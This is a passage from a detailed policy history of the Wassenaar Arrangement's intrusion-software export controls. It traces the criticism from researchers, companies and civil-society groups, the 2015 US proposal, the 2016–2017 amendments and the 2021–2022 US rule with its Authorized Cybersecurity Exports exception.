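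By July 2015 neither Anderson nor Privacy International thought such assurances were enough. Privacy International wanted the text itself to exclude all of those activities, including those that were probably exempt already, and to protect research whether or not anyone published it. It did not think official question-and-answer pages or telephone calls were authoritative enough. Anderson and the five groups wanted the technology entry to apply only to transfers for government surveillance, military use or law enforcement. Bratus (2015) also complained to BIS that its published answers had left the wording broad and vague.

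The two camps now agreed on the control's main defect but not on the remedy. Privacy International and its allies wanted to keep the control but narrow it, mostly by asking who would use the product, while some researchers wanted governments to repeal it.

### Halvar Flake's case for repeal

The security researcher known as Halvar Flake, who lived in Switzerland and worked with colleagues in many countries, objected to the control in *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015). He was concerned mainly with how officials could use the text. He argued that a vague law covering everyday conduct gives a government power over everyone it applies to, because officials can ignore most violations and pursue the people who refuse to cooperate.

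He illustrated this with an invented country, Elbonia. Bob, a young researcher there, reports several flaws in a browser to the American company that makes it, which fixes them and pays him. Elbonia's intelligence service then invites Bob for coffee. The officers mention that he has been breaking export law. They add that he can easily get permission in future, as long as the service may use each exploit for three months before he reports it.

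Flake thought the control would push researchers toward their own governments even if those governments made no threats. A researcher needs no license to sell an exploit to an agency at home, because nothing is exported, but may need one to send an explanation of the same exploit to a foreign software maker. Military contractors already have licensing staff and often separate employees by nationality, whereas a consumer software company would find such rules a nuisance and might stop hiring for this work. He feared that the open international research community would eventually split into national ones that worked mainly for the military.

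Flake overstated some of the legal risk. He wrote that he would break export law by carrying working exploits to a colleague in Germany or France without a license. The 2013 entries did not cover exploits themselves, but his laptop probably held things they did cover, such as unpublished notes on how an exploit worked or a private tool for building more of them. He also warned that analysts might no longer be able to send each other attack toolkits found on victims' machines. The entries did not cover spyware implants, but they did cover control consoles, which a toolkit may well include.

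The argument about pressure does not depend on the correct reading of the text, since Bob would give in to the officers even if they were wrong about the law. Flake offered no real case of a government doing this with the intrusion-software control, but he cited a precedent from the 1990s, when, he wrote, governments let companies export encryption products if they weakened them or gave officials a way in. Bratus and colleagues recalled that American investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, from 1993 to 1996 on suspicion of exporting munitions.

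Evidence for the drift toward governments is thin. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits, said after the 2013 change that it would deal only with approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Gannon. It later announced that it would close its French operations and move to Singapore, which is not a Wassenaar member. But VUPEN already marketed its exploits to police forces, so it was much closer to the drafters' target than to Bob. Its reaction is better evidence about the wording, because a company whose whole business was exploits concluded that the control covered it even though officials had said that exploits were outside it.

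### Companies with staff in many countries

Google (2015) told BIS that the rule should never require a license for reporting a bug so that someone could fix it. Its employees discuss flaws by e-mail, in instant messages and in bug-tracking databases, and many of these exchanges cross a border. The company expected to need thousands of licenses, and perhaps tens of thousands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*.

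That was Google's forecast for the proposed American version, which it wanted BIS to change. The number depends on how often Google's engineers explain how to exploit a flaw, which they do less often than they mention one. The basic problem came from the Wassenaar text, as Google acknowledged. It argued that only the Wassenaar members could correct the scope of the control, and it wanted them to do so at their annual meeting in December 2015. Google said it found the rules confusing even with a team of lawyers, and it proposed a simple flowchart to show people when they needed a license.

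Independent researchers have no such team. Many of them sell their findings through bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their products. Gannon reported that by May 2015 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, had helped fix more than 8,800 bugs and paid researchers almost $3 million. Katie Moussouris, its chief policy officer, said that the definition covered the fundamental components of all vulnerability research. The number of bounties affected is uncertain, because a report that does not explain how to defeat a protection falls outside the technology entry.

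Incident response is the hardest case because it cannot wait for a license. Suppose a bank with offices in London and São Paulo discovers an intruder. Its London team recovers an exploit, the implant that the exploit installed, and a copy of the program that the intruder used to control the implant. Because the drafters protected the exchange of malware samples, the team can send the exploit and the implant to Brazil without a license. But the control program is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so the rule as written requires a license to send it, even though the team only wants to study it. The team's notes on how the exploit works may need a license too.

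Even official explanations could mislead. *Exporting software and technical information* (2016), a post on the British government's export-licensing blog, gave examples of software transfers that count as exports. In one, a small company sends its partners software specially designed to modify users' data and avoid detection by monitoring tools. This description closely matches the definition of intrusion software, which was not a controlled item. A small company reading the post could easily have concluded that it needed a license.

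### The Tokyo contest

The best-known legitimate activity that the control disrupted was Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Contestants break into phones and browsers in front of judges, using flaws that the makers do not know about. The Zero Day Initiative, then part of Hewlett-Packard (HP), bought each flaw on the spot and immediately passed the details to the product's maker. It was due to sponsor the mobile version in Japan in November 2015 but pulled out that summer because of the control.

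HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest and blamed the complexity of getting "real-time import/export licenses", in a statement quoted by SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager for threat research at HP, told the security news site Threatpost that details would have to pass from the contestant to HP and on to the maker during the contest. The company could find no clear and quick way to license those transfers. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice. Timpe would not confirm the figure, though the contest's organizer, Dragos Ruiu, insisted that it was no joke.

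HP's lawyers had reason for concern. The exploits themselves could be exported freely, but contestants also explain how their exploits work, and HP passed those explanations on privately, so the technology entry could apply. But HP did not say that Japan had refused it a license, and Timpe called the withdrawal a business and legal risk decision. She and Ruiu both found Canada's version of the control much clearer. HP had sponsored the contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to do so again.

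The effect was also temporary. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, a message to a security mailing list, Ruiu (2015) called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording, but he also said that the contest would go on and looked for other sponsors. By the end of October 2017, the mobile contest was running in Tokyo with more than $500,000 in prizes, according to *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) on the Zero Day Initiative's own blog.

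### The Newcastle dissertation

For his final-year dissertation in ethical hacking at the University of Northumbria, Grant Willcox tested EMET, a free Microsoft tool that adds protections against exploits to Windows programs. He modified three published exploits to get past EMET, and one of them defeated all of its protections on a fully updated computer. When he published the dissertation in mid-2015, the pages describing the exploits were missing, and he gave the Wassenaar Arrangement as part of the reason.

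As Threatpost pointed out, the control would not have barred Willcox from releasing the exploits openly. The university stopped the release because its ethics board feared that someone would use them to attack a company, and Willcox worried that he could lose his degree if he defied the decision.

The control did affect another option Willcox considered, which was showing the work only to trusted researchers. Foreign experts on EMET could have helped him understand why two of the exploits had fallen short. He believed that he needed a license to send them the modified exploits. The control's text did not require one for the exploits, but it might have required one for an unpublished account of how they worked. In the end he planned to offer the code to security consultancies inside Britain, roughly the retreat behind national borders that Flake had predicted.

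According to iTnews' *Researcher withholds exploit details over export control concerns*, nobody involved took legal advice, and Willcox could not work out whether the control applied to academic work. He was worried by the passage on changing a program's standard execution path, which is part of the definition but does not by itself trigger a license requirement. He asked the British customs authority, which referred him to another department without answering. BIS's published answers cleared up some of his confusion, but they covered American rules and came after the university had decided.

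There are few other documented cases. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that the organizers of the March 2015 Vancouver contest had warned contestants beforehand to take legal advice. Threatpost described Willcox's work as one of the few publicly reported casualties. People who drop a project rarely announce it, so the true number could be a good deal higher, but nobody had measured it. Maurer (2016), a policy researcher, noted in a March 2016 briefing that comprehensive data were still lacking for new technologies of this kind. The two cases suggest that unclear wording affects both the well advised and the unadvised, since HP reportedly spent heavily on lawyers and Willcox spent nothing, yet both held back.

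### Which activities the text caught

The table applies the 2013 wording to the activities that critics raised. In a strong case, the activity probably needed a license on an ordinary reading, at least for some destinations. In a weak case, the text or a general exemption meant it needed no license.

| Legitimate activity | Words that caught it, or seemed to | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
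| Privately explaining to a foreign colleague or software maker how to exploit a flaw | "Technology" for the "development" of intrusion software (4.E.1.c) | Strong. Privacy International conceded it |
| Teaching foreign customers to write exploits | The same words, since technology includes technical assistance | Strong, unless the material is public |
| Exporting a testing tool sold only to vetted professionals | "Generation, operation or delivery" (4.D.4) | Strong. The retail exemption may not apply |
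| Sharing an unpublished exploit generator or ROP compiler | "Generation" (4.D.4) | Strong |
| Sending an intruder's control program to a foreign response team | "Communication with" intrusion software (4.D.4) | Strong on the text, though officials did not intend it |
| Passing on flaws at a live hacking contest | "Technology" for "development" (4.E.1.c) | Fairly strong for the explanations, weak for the exploits |
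| Sharing a private debugger built for writing exploits | "Generation" (4.D.4), because the exclusion covers only the definition | Moderate. It depends on "specially designed" |
| Repairing software while it runs | "Defeat" protective countermeasures, "standard execution path" | Moderate to weak. The tool's purpose is repair |
| Using a fuzzer that only reports crashes | "Generation" (4.D.4) | Weak. It produces no exploit |
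| Reporting a flaw without explaining how to exploit it | "Technology" for "development" (4.E.1.c) | Weak |
| Sending an exploit or spyware sample abroad | The definition of intrusion software | Weak. No entry covers the sample itself |
| Publishing an exploit or presenting it at an open conference | The definition, and 4.E.1.c | Weak. Public material is exempt |
| Writing browser add-ons or firewalls | "Standard execution path" | Very weak. They normally fail the other half of the definition |

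## Putting the definition into force: the US proposal of 2015

Exporters in the European Union had to follow the 2013 entries from the start of 2015, but the United States had not yet written them into law. BIS normally adopts Wassenaar changes by publishing a final rule, but this time officials became worried while drafting it (Wolf 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*). Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software might be far broader than his department had originally understood. He feared that it could harm the cyber defenses of both the government and private companies.

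BIS therefore published a proposal on 20 May 2015 and gave the public 60 days to comment, a step that Wolf called "unprecedented" for Wassenaar entries. The law did not require this, because it exempts rules on foreign affairs from the usual comment procedure. The proposal was stricter than the Wassenaar text in several ways, probably because BIS expected it to affect very few products. Officials told Privacy International that an initial review had found only a handful of items in the spyware category. Most of the affected items already needed a license because they used encryption.

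### A license for every country except Canada

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) grouped the intrusion-software and network-surveillance entries as "cybersecurity items". Exporters would need a license to send these items to any country except Canada. BIS also withheld nearly every license exception, including the one for shipments to close allies. Almost the only exception it kept was for exports to the US government or on its behalf.

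The most damaging loss was the exception for mass-market software, which implements the Wassenaar retail exemption in US law. BIS barred cybersecurity software from using it, arguing that most encryption software could not use it either. A British company that sold a testing program to anyone on its website would thus need no license to export it, but an American competitor would need one to sell a similar program to a customer in London.

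Freely published software remained outside the regulations, so the open-source version of Metasploit was unaffected. The change would have closed the gap that let BlackShades, the $40 spyware program, escape the control because it was on open sale, but it would also have applied the same requirement to every commercial testing tool that matched the entries.

Besides completing the usual application form, the exporter would have to describe the product's functions and user interfaces, identify any components from other companies, and either explain how the product was prevented from using rootkits or zero-day exploits or state that it could use them. BIS could also ask for the source code for the controlled functions. It estimated that the standard application took 58 minutes and regarded the extra details as normal supporting information.

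BIS promised to look favorably on some applications:

- exports to American companies and their subsidiaries, except in certain countries, which included China, Russia and Ukraine according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*
- exports to "foreign commercial partners" in a list of friendly countries
- exports to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

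The US would judge other license applications case by case, taking human rights into account. A foreign commercial partner had to have a contract with the American company and a business need for that company's confidential information. A regular supplier would generally meet these conditions, but a stranger who had just found a flaw in the company's browser would not.

The proposal also included a "policy of presumptive denial" for products that contained or supported rootkits or zero-day exploits, which meant that BIS would normally refuse a license. BIS evidently had spyware in mind. But testing tools such as Metasploit accept add-on modules, and researchers often publish a newly found flaw by releasing a module for one of these tools. Since anyone can write a module, the maker of such a tool can't promise that it will never support a zero-day exploit.

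The introduction to the rule caused as much alarm as the legal text. British officials had said that they did not mean to control security research products, but BIS wrote that the entries included penetration-testing products. It also wrote that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". Most security companies do some proprietary research, meaning research they keep to themselves. The Wassenaar entry covers only know-how required to develop intrusion software, but BIS's wording could easily be read as covering the study of flaws as well.

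BIS admitted that it did not know what the rule would do. It asked the public four questions, including whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research, audits, testing or screening" and companies' ability to protect networks. It also asked how many additional licenses the rule would require and how long it would take to describe a product.

The network-surveillance entry attracted much less criticism. BIS pointed out that US rules also forbid exporting equipment that the exporter intends to be combined into a controlled system. This partly answered the worry that vendors would divide a monitoring center's functions among separate products.

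### The official answers

BIS immediately received questions, some from other parts of the US government. It responded in June with a page of frequently asked questions, which had grown to 32 entries by the time the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), an American digital-rights group, submitted its comment.

Some of the answers were clear and useful. BIS confirmed that exploits, malware samples and published research needed no license, and that the proposed rule did not cover antivirus programs. Owners could still jailbreak their phones at home. Other answers were just as clear but alarming. The rule had no exception for transfers within a company, and sharing a criminal's exploit toolkit with foreign colleagues could require a license if the toolkit was specially designed to generate intrusion software.

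Bratus asked Iván Arce, who had co-founded a company that made penetration-testing software, what the answer about transfers within a company would mean in practice. Arce described an American corporation with a foreign subsidiary that runs 3,000 devices. Headquarters owns Canvas, a commercial testing tool with an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw, and the subsidiary's administrator wants to know which devices are at risk. Headquarters could apply for a license to send her the tool, but attackers would be using the flaw while it waited. It could instead run the test from the United States, but that would probably mean loosening the subsidiary's defenses to let the test traffic through, and might still require a license.

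The most confusing answers concerned what a researcher may tell a software maker. Answer 10 said that a researcher did not need a license to send the maker code that exploited a flaw, but answer 4 said that "information on how to prepare the exploit for delivery" was controlled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could not see how anyone could submit a working proof of concept without violating answer 4.

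The two answers are consistent because the first is about code and the second about know-how, a distinction made explicit in answer 24. But this did little to make the position more practical, because a maker that receives only the code has to rediscover what the researcher already knows. Bratus added that makers who lack the explanation often block the particular exploit and leave the underlying flaw in place.

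Answer 4 also said that information about a flaw and its causes was not controlled. Google told BIS that such information sometimes could be controlled. If a flaw is unusual enough, a full account of its cause gives a skilled reader most of what they need to exploit it. Randy Wheeler, a BIS official, said publicly that technology for finding, studying and testing a vulnerability would not be controlled, but that the agency was still uncertain about the scope of the technology entry.

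In another answer, BIS said that the definition left out malware that only leaves evidence of a successful break-in. Bratus replied that this was impossible. To leave evidence, an exploit must make the program do something its developers never intended, such as opening the Windows calculator, a common way of proving that an attack worked. The instruction to open the calculator comes from outside and takes the program off its standard execution path, so the exploit has one of the two effects in the definition. Bratus was right about the wording. In practice it affected the tools that produce such proofs, since BIS's answer on exploits meant that the proofs themselves could still be exported freely.

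BIS also did not define "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" in its answers. It explained that a zero-day exploit was not itself controlled, but that it would presume a product designed to deliver one to be "offensive by design". It did not expect many applications for such products. Bratus objected that "zero-day" only means new to somebody, who could be the software's maker, the target or the research community, and that antivirus programs use rootkit techniques to watch the rest of the system. An exporter could not easily tell whether the presumption applied.

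The Electronic Frontier Foundation attributed much of the confusion to BIS repeating the Wassenaar wording without saying what it was trying to control, which left readers to guess whether the rule covered only systems designed for governments. The group said that researchers would be better off with a clear rule they disagreed with than with an unclear one whose apparent aims they supported. It also argued that the rule was probably unconstitutional, because it would restrain speech in advance and was too vague for a rule backed by criminal penalties, which must be clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. No court considered these arguments, since the rule never took effect.

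### The public comments

BIS received more than 260 comments, "virtually all of them negative" according to Wolf. CompTIA's *Industry Continues Push for Major Overhaul of Proposed Rule* reports comments from CompTIA and 263 others, while a Symantec executive later put the total at about 300. The commenters disagreed about whether BIS could fix the rule or the Wassenaar members would have to rewrite the control.

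Google asked the Wassenaar members to correct the scope, and it asked BIS for a standing exception that would let anyone report a flaw to a manufacturer, including the exploit and any controlled information that went with it. It also wanted global companies to be able to share information about intrusion software with their own engineers wherever they worked. Google had a direct interest in both kinds of sharing. It had paid more than $4 million to outside researchers from more than 30 countries for reporting flaws.

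Symantec, then the largest security software company in the world, estimated that it would initially need about 1,000 new licenses, compared with fewer than a dozen applications a year under the existing rules. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (McGuire, 2016), company vice president Cheri McGuire said that collecting the information for new applications would take six months. The proposal could also have interrupted penetration tests, because testers often find something unexpected and need to test it further. If that required a different tool or exploit, the team might have to wait for another license while the network remained open to attack.

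These forecasts are hard to reconcile with BIS's handful of products, probably because the two sides were counting different things. BIS seems to have counted products on sale that matched the entries. The companies also counted conversations, bug reports and internal tools, because the technology entry and the deemed-export rule covered those too.

McGuire overstated parts of her case. She implied that engineers could not have discussed Heartbleed without a license, although the flaw was already public by then. Her argument was stronger for companies that must test their networks under rules or industry standards, such as banks and electricity suppliers. They would have needed export licenses to use some of the required tools on their foreign networks.

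She objected mainly that the control described tools, although attackers and defenders differ in their intent. She said that the State Department, which negotiates for the United States at Wassenaar, had repeatedly told industry that intent was not up for debate. Symantec concluded that no list of exceptions could fix the rule, because new defensive products would soon fall outside any list. It preferred to pursue abusers through criminal law and financial sanctions.

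In July 2015 Symantec, FireEye and several other security companies formed the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity, Karen Epper Hoffman reported in SC Media. The coalition's lawyer, Alan Cohn, accepted that governments wanted to keep surveillance software out of certain hands, but he argued that a list of controlled items was the wrong way to do it.

The civil-society groups disagreed with that conclusion. In a joint filing, Anderson, Access, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and New America's Open Technology Institute began with the evidence of abuse, noting that Hacking Team's leaked customer list included Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. The groups supported licensing such products and believed BIS could write a suitable rule within the wording the United States had accepted.

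They asked BIS to restore the mass-market exception and add one for defensive work by non-government users, such as bug bounties and tests approved by the system's owner. These exceptions would do little to help vendors like FinFisher, which sold only to governments. They also argued that withholding the mass-market exception only in the United States would burden American firms without protecting anyone, since many spyware companies were foreign.

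The groups wanted tougher scrutiny than BIS had proposed for whatever remained under control. They objected to favorable treatment for any buyer of powerful surveillance tools, including allied governments. They wanted BIS to drop its presumption against rootkits and zero-day exploits and to presume denial for buyers with a record of violating human rights. Applicants would have to disclose whether they marketed the product mainly to police or intelligence agencies and whether they worked with spyware vendors. Sales brochures would be useful evidence because spyware companies promote their products to governments at specialist trade fairs and in language quite unlike a testing firm's.

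The groups also pointed out that the existing US definition of a government end user excluded telecommunications companies and internet providers, so an exception for non-government users could let a state buy spyware through its phone company. Leaked documents described a FinFisher system for inserting spyware into the traffic of Turkmenistan's telecom company. The filing asked BIS to count state-controlled companies as government buyers.

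Privacy International likewise asked for "explicit protections and exceptions for research". The joint filing and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both asked BIS to publish a revised draft for another round of comments before issuing a final rule.

### Inherited faults and added faults

Bratus told BIS which of his objections were to the Wassenaar text and which were to the American proposal. This distinction was often missed in the public argument, but it mattered because BIS could remove its own additions unilaterally, while changing the control list required the consent of all the other members. According to the official answers, each state chooses its own license exceptions and licensing policy.

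| Complaint | Where it came from | What BIS could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The definition fits testing, repair and research tools | Wassenaar definition | Soften it with exceptions |
| Privately explaining an exploit to a foreign software maker may need a license | Wassenaar entry 4.E.1.c | Create an exception for reporting flaws |
| The same explanation to a foreign colleague in the United States may need a license | US deemed-export rule, applied to 4.E.1.c | Create an exception for colleagues |
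| Retail software loses its exemption | US proposal | Restore it |
| No exceptions for allies or for transfers within a company | US proposal | Add them |
| Presumption of denial for rootkit and zero-day capabilities | US proposal | Delete it |
| Source code on request | US proposal, following encryption practice | Delete it |
| "Proprietary research" named as controlled technology | BIS's explanation of 4.E.1.c | Withdraw the sentence |

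BIS had the power to fix most of these problems. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accordingly called the Wassenaar amendment "less troubling" than the American plan for applying it. Representative Jim Langevin of Rhode Island, who led much of the opposition in Congress, took the opposite view. He said in February 2016 that there was no way to interpret the control's plain language without catching many important security products.

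Galperin was right about how much BIS had added, but a US exception would have applied only to exports under US law. If an engineer in California sent an analysis to a colleague in Germany, a new exception could cover that message, but the colleague's reply would be a German export. Companies with offices in many Wassenaar countries therefore had good reason to want the shared text changed, even if BIS gave them everything they asked for.

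### Congress and the return to Wassenaar

Langevin and several colleagues submitted their concerns during the comment period. On 16 December 2015, he and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, sent Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, a letter signed by 125 members of Congress from both parties. They urged the administration to renegotiate the control or revise it heavily.

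Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 12 January 2016. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), shows that members of both parties accepted the goal of keeping spyware from repressive governments but doubted the method. John Ratcliffe, who chaired one of the subcommittees, noted that Congress had passed a law the month before to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, and asked whether the export control would undermine it. Cedric Richmond, the senior Democrat on the same subcommittee, suggested that repressive governments cut off from legal sellers might buy from criminals instead.

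The State Department had the most reason to defend the control, because it had negotiated it. Ann Ganzer, who directed its office for conventional arms, conceded that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). All the industry witnesses wanted the United States to reopen the agreement.

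Witnesses gave different accounts of the proposal's status. McGuire said that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it in July 2015. Wolf said that his department was still reviewing the comments and had not decided what to do next, but would certainly not put the rule into force as proposed. He singled out complaints about the technology entry, which commenters feared would stop companies from discussing a flaw with the outsider who had found it.

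The administration settled the matter within weeks, submitting a proposal to the other Wassenaar members in late February. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced it on 1 March in a letter to companies and associations that had commented. According to *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016), the United States asked the group to eliminate the controls on technology required for developing intrusion software. This entry had worried Wolf's officials before they published anything, and researchers had their strongest case against it. The request did not cover the entries on software and equipment, so makers of commercial testing tools had less to gain from it.

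Pritzker warned that all 41 members would have to agree and that she could not predict whether they would. Negotiators were due to discuss the American request in April, along with about 80 other proposals, and to make final decisions at the plenary meeting in December 2016. Langevin worried that other countries would be reluctant to reopen the wording, which many of them had already put into their own laws. Meanwhile, American companies could export cybersecurity items under the old rules, including the encryption controls that already applied to many of those items.

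## Repairing the definition: the 2016 and 2017 changes and the US rules of 2021 and 2022

The Wassenaar members mostly refused the American request at their plenary in Vienna on 6–8 December 2016. They kept the entry on technology for developing intrusion software, which the United States had wanted to delete, and changed a few words in the entries on equipment and software. A year later, they added exemptions for people who report flaws or respond to break-ins. The United States then took more than four years to put the repaired control into its own law.

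### A few words in December 2016

The only line about intrusion software in the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of the 2016 changes lists new headings for entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. The 2013 headings covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The 2016 headings cover tools for its "generation, command and control, or delivery".

"Command and control" is the security industry's term for how an attacker directs machines he has already broken into, and it describes FinFisher's console well. The old wording also fitted some defensive work. For example, antivirus laboratories run captured spyware on sealed-off computers to see what it does, and researchers set up decoy servers to receive the messages that spyware sends back to its operator. A tool built for either job arguably operates intrusion software or communicates with it, but does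 not command it.

BIS and Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, later listed this change among the results of the 2017 negotiations. The official lists show that it was agreed in 2016, so that year's meeting achieved slightly more than its critics acknowledged.

The Wassenaar members agreed to little of what the American delegation wanted in 2016. Congressman Jim Langevin said in his office's *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session* that he was "deeply disappointed", particularly about the technology entry. Katie Moussouris, who advised the delegation, called the outcome a bummer but expected to try again the next year. The trade news site SecurityWeek concluded that all the existing concerns about security research remained. It quoted Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7, who warned that researchers might need licenses to share exploit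 code across borders and that multinational companies might need them to send testing software to their own subsidiaries. Geiger was right about the testing software but wrong about the exploit code, which had never been on the list.

John King, a British export-control official, explained the control in July 2017 in slides titled *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2017). His examples of controlled items were penetration-testing software and a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement. Two years earlier, British officials had told Privacy International that restricting commercial testing tools was not their main aim. King listed malware samples, open-source testing software and bug bounty reports as not controlled. Including bug bounty reports was a generous reading, because the technology entry still had no exemption for reporting a flaw.

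### The exemptions of December 2017

The members added that exemption at their next plenary, along with one for incident response and another for software updates. Each change answers a complaint that researchers or companies had made since 2013:

| Complaint | Wording from 2013 | Repaired wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entries described defensive tools as well as spyware consoles | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" (4.A.5, 4.D.4) | "generation, command and control, or delivery" | December 2016 |
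| Programs that update other software could count as delivery tools | No exclusion for updates (4.D.4) | Excludes software limited to providing authorized updates | December 2017 |
| Explaining a flaw to a foreign software maker could require a license | Covered know-how whatever the reason for sharing it (4.E.1.a, 4.E.1.c) | Does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" | December 2017 |
| Responders could not send their findings abroad without a license | The same | Does not apply to "cyber incident response" | December 2017 |

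The exclusion for updates has two conditions. The update must operate only with the authorization of the owner or administrator of the system that receives it, and the updated program must be neither intrusion software nor a tool controlled under 4.D.4. The second condition prevents a spyware company from shipping its console as an "upgrade" to a harmless program.

Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, explained that the exclusion was needed to keep general-purpose programming tools and self-updating antivirus products out of the control. The exclusion probably also covers the hot-patching tools that Bratus and colleagues had worried about, if those tools only patch. Jailbreaking tools are less likely to qualify because, although the phone's owner authorizes the jailbreak, the tool works by delivering an exploit, which few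 people would call an update.

Vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response have definitions of their own:

- **Vulnerability disclosure** is the process of identifying a vulnerability, reporting or communicating it to certain people, or analyzing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".
- **Cyber incident response** is the process of exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with those people so that they can address the incident.

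In both cases the people must be "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", which means fixing the problem or organizing the fix. The definitions set no limit on how detailed or dangerous the information may be. The German researcher in the earlier example can send the Brazilian app maker her three pages on defeating the phone's memory protections, because the company will repair the app. If she sends the same pages to a friend in Brazil who collects exploits, the exemption does not apply.

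A second note preserves each government's right to check that exporters are complying. BIS interpreted this as permission to ask for information about exempt transfers, and said it did not intend the note to add compliance work. A company that relies on the exemption would still be wise to keep a record of whom it told and why.

The exemptions answered the researchers' strongest objection and solved a practical problem that four members of Congress had raised in a 2015 letter to BIS. Software makers often receive bug reports at a shared e-mail address, so a researcher cannot know the nationality of everyone who will read the report. Under the new notes, the readers' nationality no longer matters for the know-how in the report, as long as their job is to get the flaw fixed.

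### Objections that stayed unanswered

The members did not change the definition of intrusion software. It still refers to defeating "protective countermeasures" and to a program's "standard execution path", the two phrases computer scientists had criticized most. The status of a private debugger built for writing exploits also remains uncertain.

The word "generation" also remained in both entries. A company that keeps its exploit generator or ROP compiler private still needs a license to export it, on the same terms as in 2013. The same is true of a penetration-testing product supplied only to vetted professionals, unless a national exception applies.

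The two exemptions apply to the technology entries but not to software. In the earlier example of the London bank, the response team can now send its notes on the exploit to São Paulo, but the intruder's control program is still covered by 4.D.4. The new phrase "command and control" fits that program even better than the old wording did. Hinck also noted that the repairs did not clearly help legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

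A government can close the gap in its own law. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) defines cyber incident response to include exchanging necessary information "or 'software'", which is wider than the 2017 text. But the wider wording helps a London team only where the exemption itself covers the software it wants to send.

Moussouris welcomed the 2017 changes as fixes for the industry's complaints, and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also praised them. BIS was more cautious and, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, said it had not decided whether to negotiate again in 2018, put the text into force or ask for more comments. In October 2018 it updated US rules to match the 2017 Wassenaar list, except for the intrusion-software and network-surveillance entries.

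### The US rule and its new exception

BIS published an interim rule on 21 October 2021. The Commerce Department wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule's formal reasons for control were national security and anti-terrorism.

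The rule adopted the revised Wassenaar entries and kept a broad license requirement. BIS had offered almost no license exceptions in 2015, but it now created one, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that allows exports to most of the world without an application. It also listed the situations in which the exception does not apply. The rule also dropped the presumption against products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities.

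The interim rule attracted only 12 comments. It took effect on 7 March 2022 after a 45-day delay, and BIS published a final version on 26 May. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulation, shows no amendment to the exception between then and 6 August 2026.

An exporter can work through the rule in five steps:

1. **Item.** The exporter first checks whether the item is controlled at all. Published material is outside the regulations. Exploits and malware samples are intrusion software, which is not on the list, and know-how shared for disclosure or incident response is exempt. A finished product that uses encryption usually stays under the older encryption entries, which have their own exception.
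2. **Destination.** ACE is not available for countries under US embargo or comparable sanctions, or for releases to their nationals inside the United States.
3. **Government users.** A government body in a Country Group D country needs a license, as does anyone acting on its behalf. Group D consists of countries that raise US concerns about national security or weapons proliferation, or that are under a US arms embargo.
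4. **Private users.** A private recipient needs a license only if it is located in a country in D:1 (national security) or D:5 (arms embargo), such as China or Russia. Even there, ACE covers disclosure and incident response.
5. **Use.** ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or systems without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

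ACE has two further allowances for private users in D:1 and D:5 countries. First, recipients that BIS calls "favorable treatment cybersecurity end users" may receive the intrusion-related items but not network-surveillance systems. These recipients are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. Second, ACE covers deemed exports, so an American company can explain an exploit technique to a Chinese engineer in its California office without a license, unless the engineer is acting for a government.

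The government category is wide. BIS added a list to the final rule in response to complaints that its first definition was vague. The list includes government-operated research institutions and international governmental organizations. Telecommunications companies, internet providers, airports and railways also count if a government owns at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. The civil-society groups had asked for something like this in 2015. But favored users never count as government bodies, so a state-owned bank or a public hospital in a Group D country can receive a testing tool under ACE.

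Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are in Group D but also on a list of friendlier countries, and Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes two exceptions for their governments. An exporter may send these countries' police or courts "digital artifacts", meaning traces on a system that show how someone used or compromised it. The artifacts must relate to an incident at a favored user, such as a bank, and the recipients must need them for an investigation or prosecution. An exporter may also send these countries' national incident response teams any cybersecurity item for responding to incidents, disclosing flaws or investigating attacks.

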